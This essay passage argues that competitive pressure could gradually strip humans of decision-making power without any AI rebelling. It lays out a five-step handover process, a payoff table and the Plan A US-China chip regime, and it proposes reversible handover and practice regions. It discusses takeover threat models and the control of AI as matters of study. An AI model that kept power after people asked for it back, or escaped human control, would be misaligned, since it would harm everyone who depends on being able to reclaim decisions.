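If competition makes it hard for companies to slow down, it could also make it hard for people to keep choosing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebelling. They thought economies and states had served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Ball describes how competition could remove people from one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason. He calls the belief that this is inevitable the "silent consensus", and he despises it. Taken together, their arguments suggest a process like this:

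1. A company's AI becomes better than its managers at some decisions, such as choosing suppliers, even when the managers use AI themselves. Asking a manager to approve each decision now only causes delay.
2. The company stops asking, and its costs fall. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business.
3. Governments now have to regulate companies that act faster than officials can follow. They use AI first for advice, then to draft rules, and finally to make decisions. Rival states put pressure on one another to do likewise.
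4. Governments come to rely on AI for tax revenue and defence, so they can afford to ignore their citizens. A strike achieves nothing when machines do the work.
5. People forget how to make the decisions they have given up. If they later want them back, they have neither the bargaining power nor the skill.

The second step can happen even if nobody wants it, as an invented example shows. Two companies each earn $10 million a year, and the managers of each would give up $3 million of that to stay in charge. If one company drops human approval while the other keeps it, the first takes $5 million of the other's earnings.

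| What the company does | Its value to the managers if its rival keeps human approval | Its value to the managers if its rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps human approval | $10m + $3m = $13m | $5m + $3m = $8m |
| Drops human approval | $15m | $10m |

Whatever the rival does, each company does better by dropping approval. Both therefore drop it and end up with $10 million, when they could have had the equivalent of $13 million. (Their customers may get cheaper goods, so voters might not thank a government that stopped them.)

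This assumes that human approval brings a company no benefit. If managers still catch expensive mistakes, a company that removes those managers will do worse. The tasks in which OpenAI's researchers had to step in suggest that managers often do catch such mistakes at present. The pressure to remove them would be much greater if AI improved so much that human corrections usually made things worse.

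The best evidence that governments have begun on the third step comes from Britain. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, and reports that an act of Parliament contains text written by a language model. Officials also use AI to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings. A minister who reads only the summary learns only what the AI included. But members of Parliament still voted on the act, and drafting a line of law is very different from deciding what the law should be. Dunn worries mainly about power passing to the foreign companies that own the models. Using British models could reduce that risk, but officials would depend on AI just as much.

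People have influence to lose even though nobody controls the world today. Ball accepts that there is no "we" in charge, but says that human beings together still have more influence over events than anything else does. That shared influence gives the bus driver no particular part in anything. He does have some leverage, because people in power need drivers, taxpayers and soldiers. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, he could lose that leverage without ever having noticed that he had it.

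### How people might keep the choice

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes handover and is glad that more people are discussing it seriously, but he warns that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thinks strong pressures will push people towards handover, and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way. He calls it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a better idea of what to do with it. Altman has also said that preventing a handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

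A law requiring human approval would stop the two companies from undercutting each other, but a company abroad could still undercut them both. The law might also achieve very little, since it can't easily make managers understand what they sign. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people still have over institutions, so that a gradual loss would at least be visible. They also suggested limiting AI's influence, for example through regulation and taxes, and strengthening democratic institutions.

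The most detailed attempt to deal with competition between states is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would agree to regulate AI together, on terms that work even if each expects the other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would also trace existing chips through customer records, and the forecasters estimate that this could find 98.5% of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country could see what the other was doing.

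With the race under control, the two countries would develop AI at a moderate pace. Going too fast could lead to AI that nobody can control, or to social upheaval. But if they go too slowly, the agreement might collapse, as arms treaties have. A country could also use hidden chips to build a dangerous military AI, though the forecasters think that would take more than ten years with 1.5% of the chip supply. And as technology improves, people might be able to train such an AI on ordinary equipment. The plan is therefore to finish the work within a decade or two.

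Plan A would ease the third step more than any national law could, because a government that kept its slow human decision-making would not have to fear that its main rival was racing ahead. It would not settle what people should do with the time. Teslo calls *AI 2040*, the document that sets out the plan, the most concrete account of handover. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, which finds the scenario unconvincing, says it gives people "gods as servants". The two descriptions may be compatible, because people whose AI servants make every decision have handed over control.

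Timing is another problem, because the equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to develop. By November, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario placed an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. If he is right, the two governments would have to begin almost immediately. Alexander admits that the plan is a wish list and assumes America will make only good choices.

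If people can't avoid a handover, they could try to make it reversible. An AI might make certain decisions for a fixed term, perhaps to get the world through a dangerous few years, while parliaments and courts stayed in place to take those decisions back. This would meet Mill's objection, and people born later could end the arrangement.

A reversible handover requires an AI that gives up power when people ask. Alexander's soldiers would have to obey a vote to disband them even if they were sure the voters were making a mistake. It also requires people who can take the work back. A parliament could keep its building, members and procedures for thirty years while no member drafted a budget. Members who reviewed the AI's budgets might feel well prepared, but finding fault with a budget is easier than writing one. If AI caused the Polish doctors to find fewer growths when they worked without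 it, their results are a small warning that skills can fade quickly.

People could keep these skills by practising. Each year, one region might run its schools, hospitals and finances without AI. This would give many people a real part in government, because the region's results would depend on them. The work would also not be invented, as the tasks of James's army would be after AGI. A reserve of people who know how to govern is useful even if nobody ever calls on it, just as a volunteer fire brigade is useful in a year without fires.

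The practice would do some harm, just as it does to patients when their clinic switches off its AI for the day. Some schools would be worse that year, and some patients might die. Voters in the other regions would see this every year, and the better the AI governed, the harder it would be to persuade them that the exercise was worthwhile.
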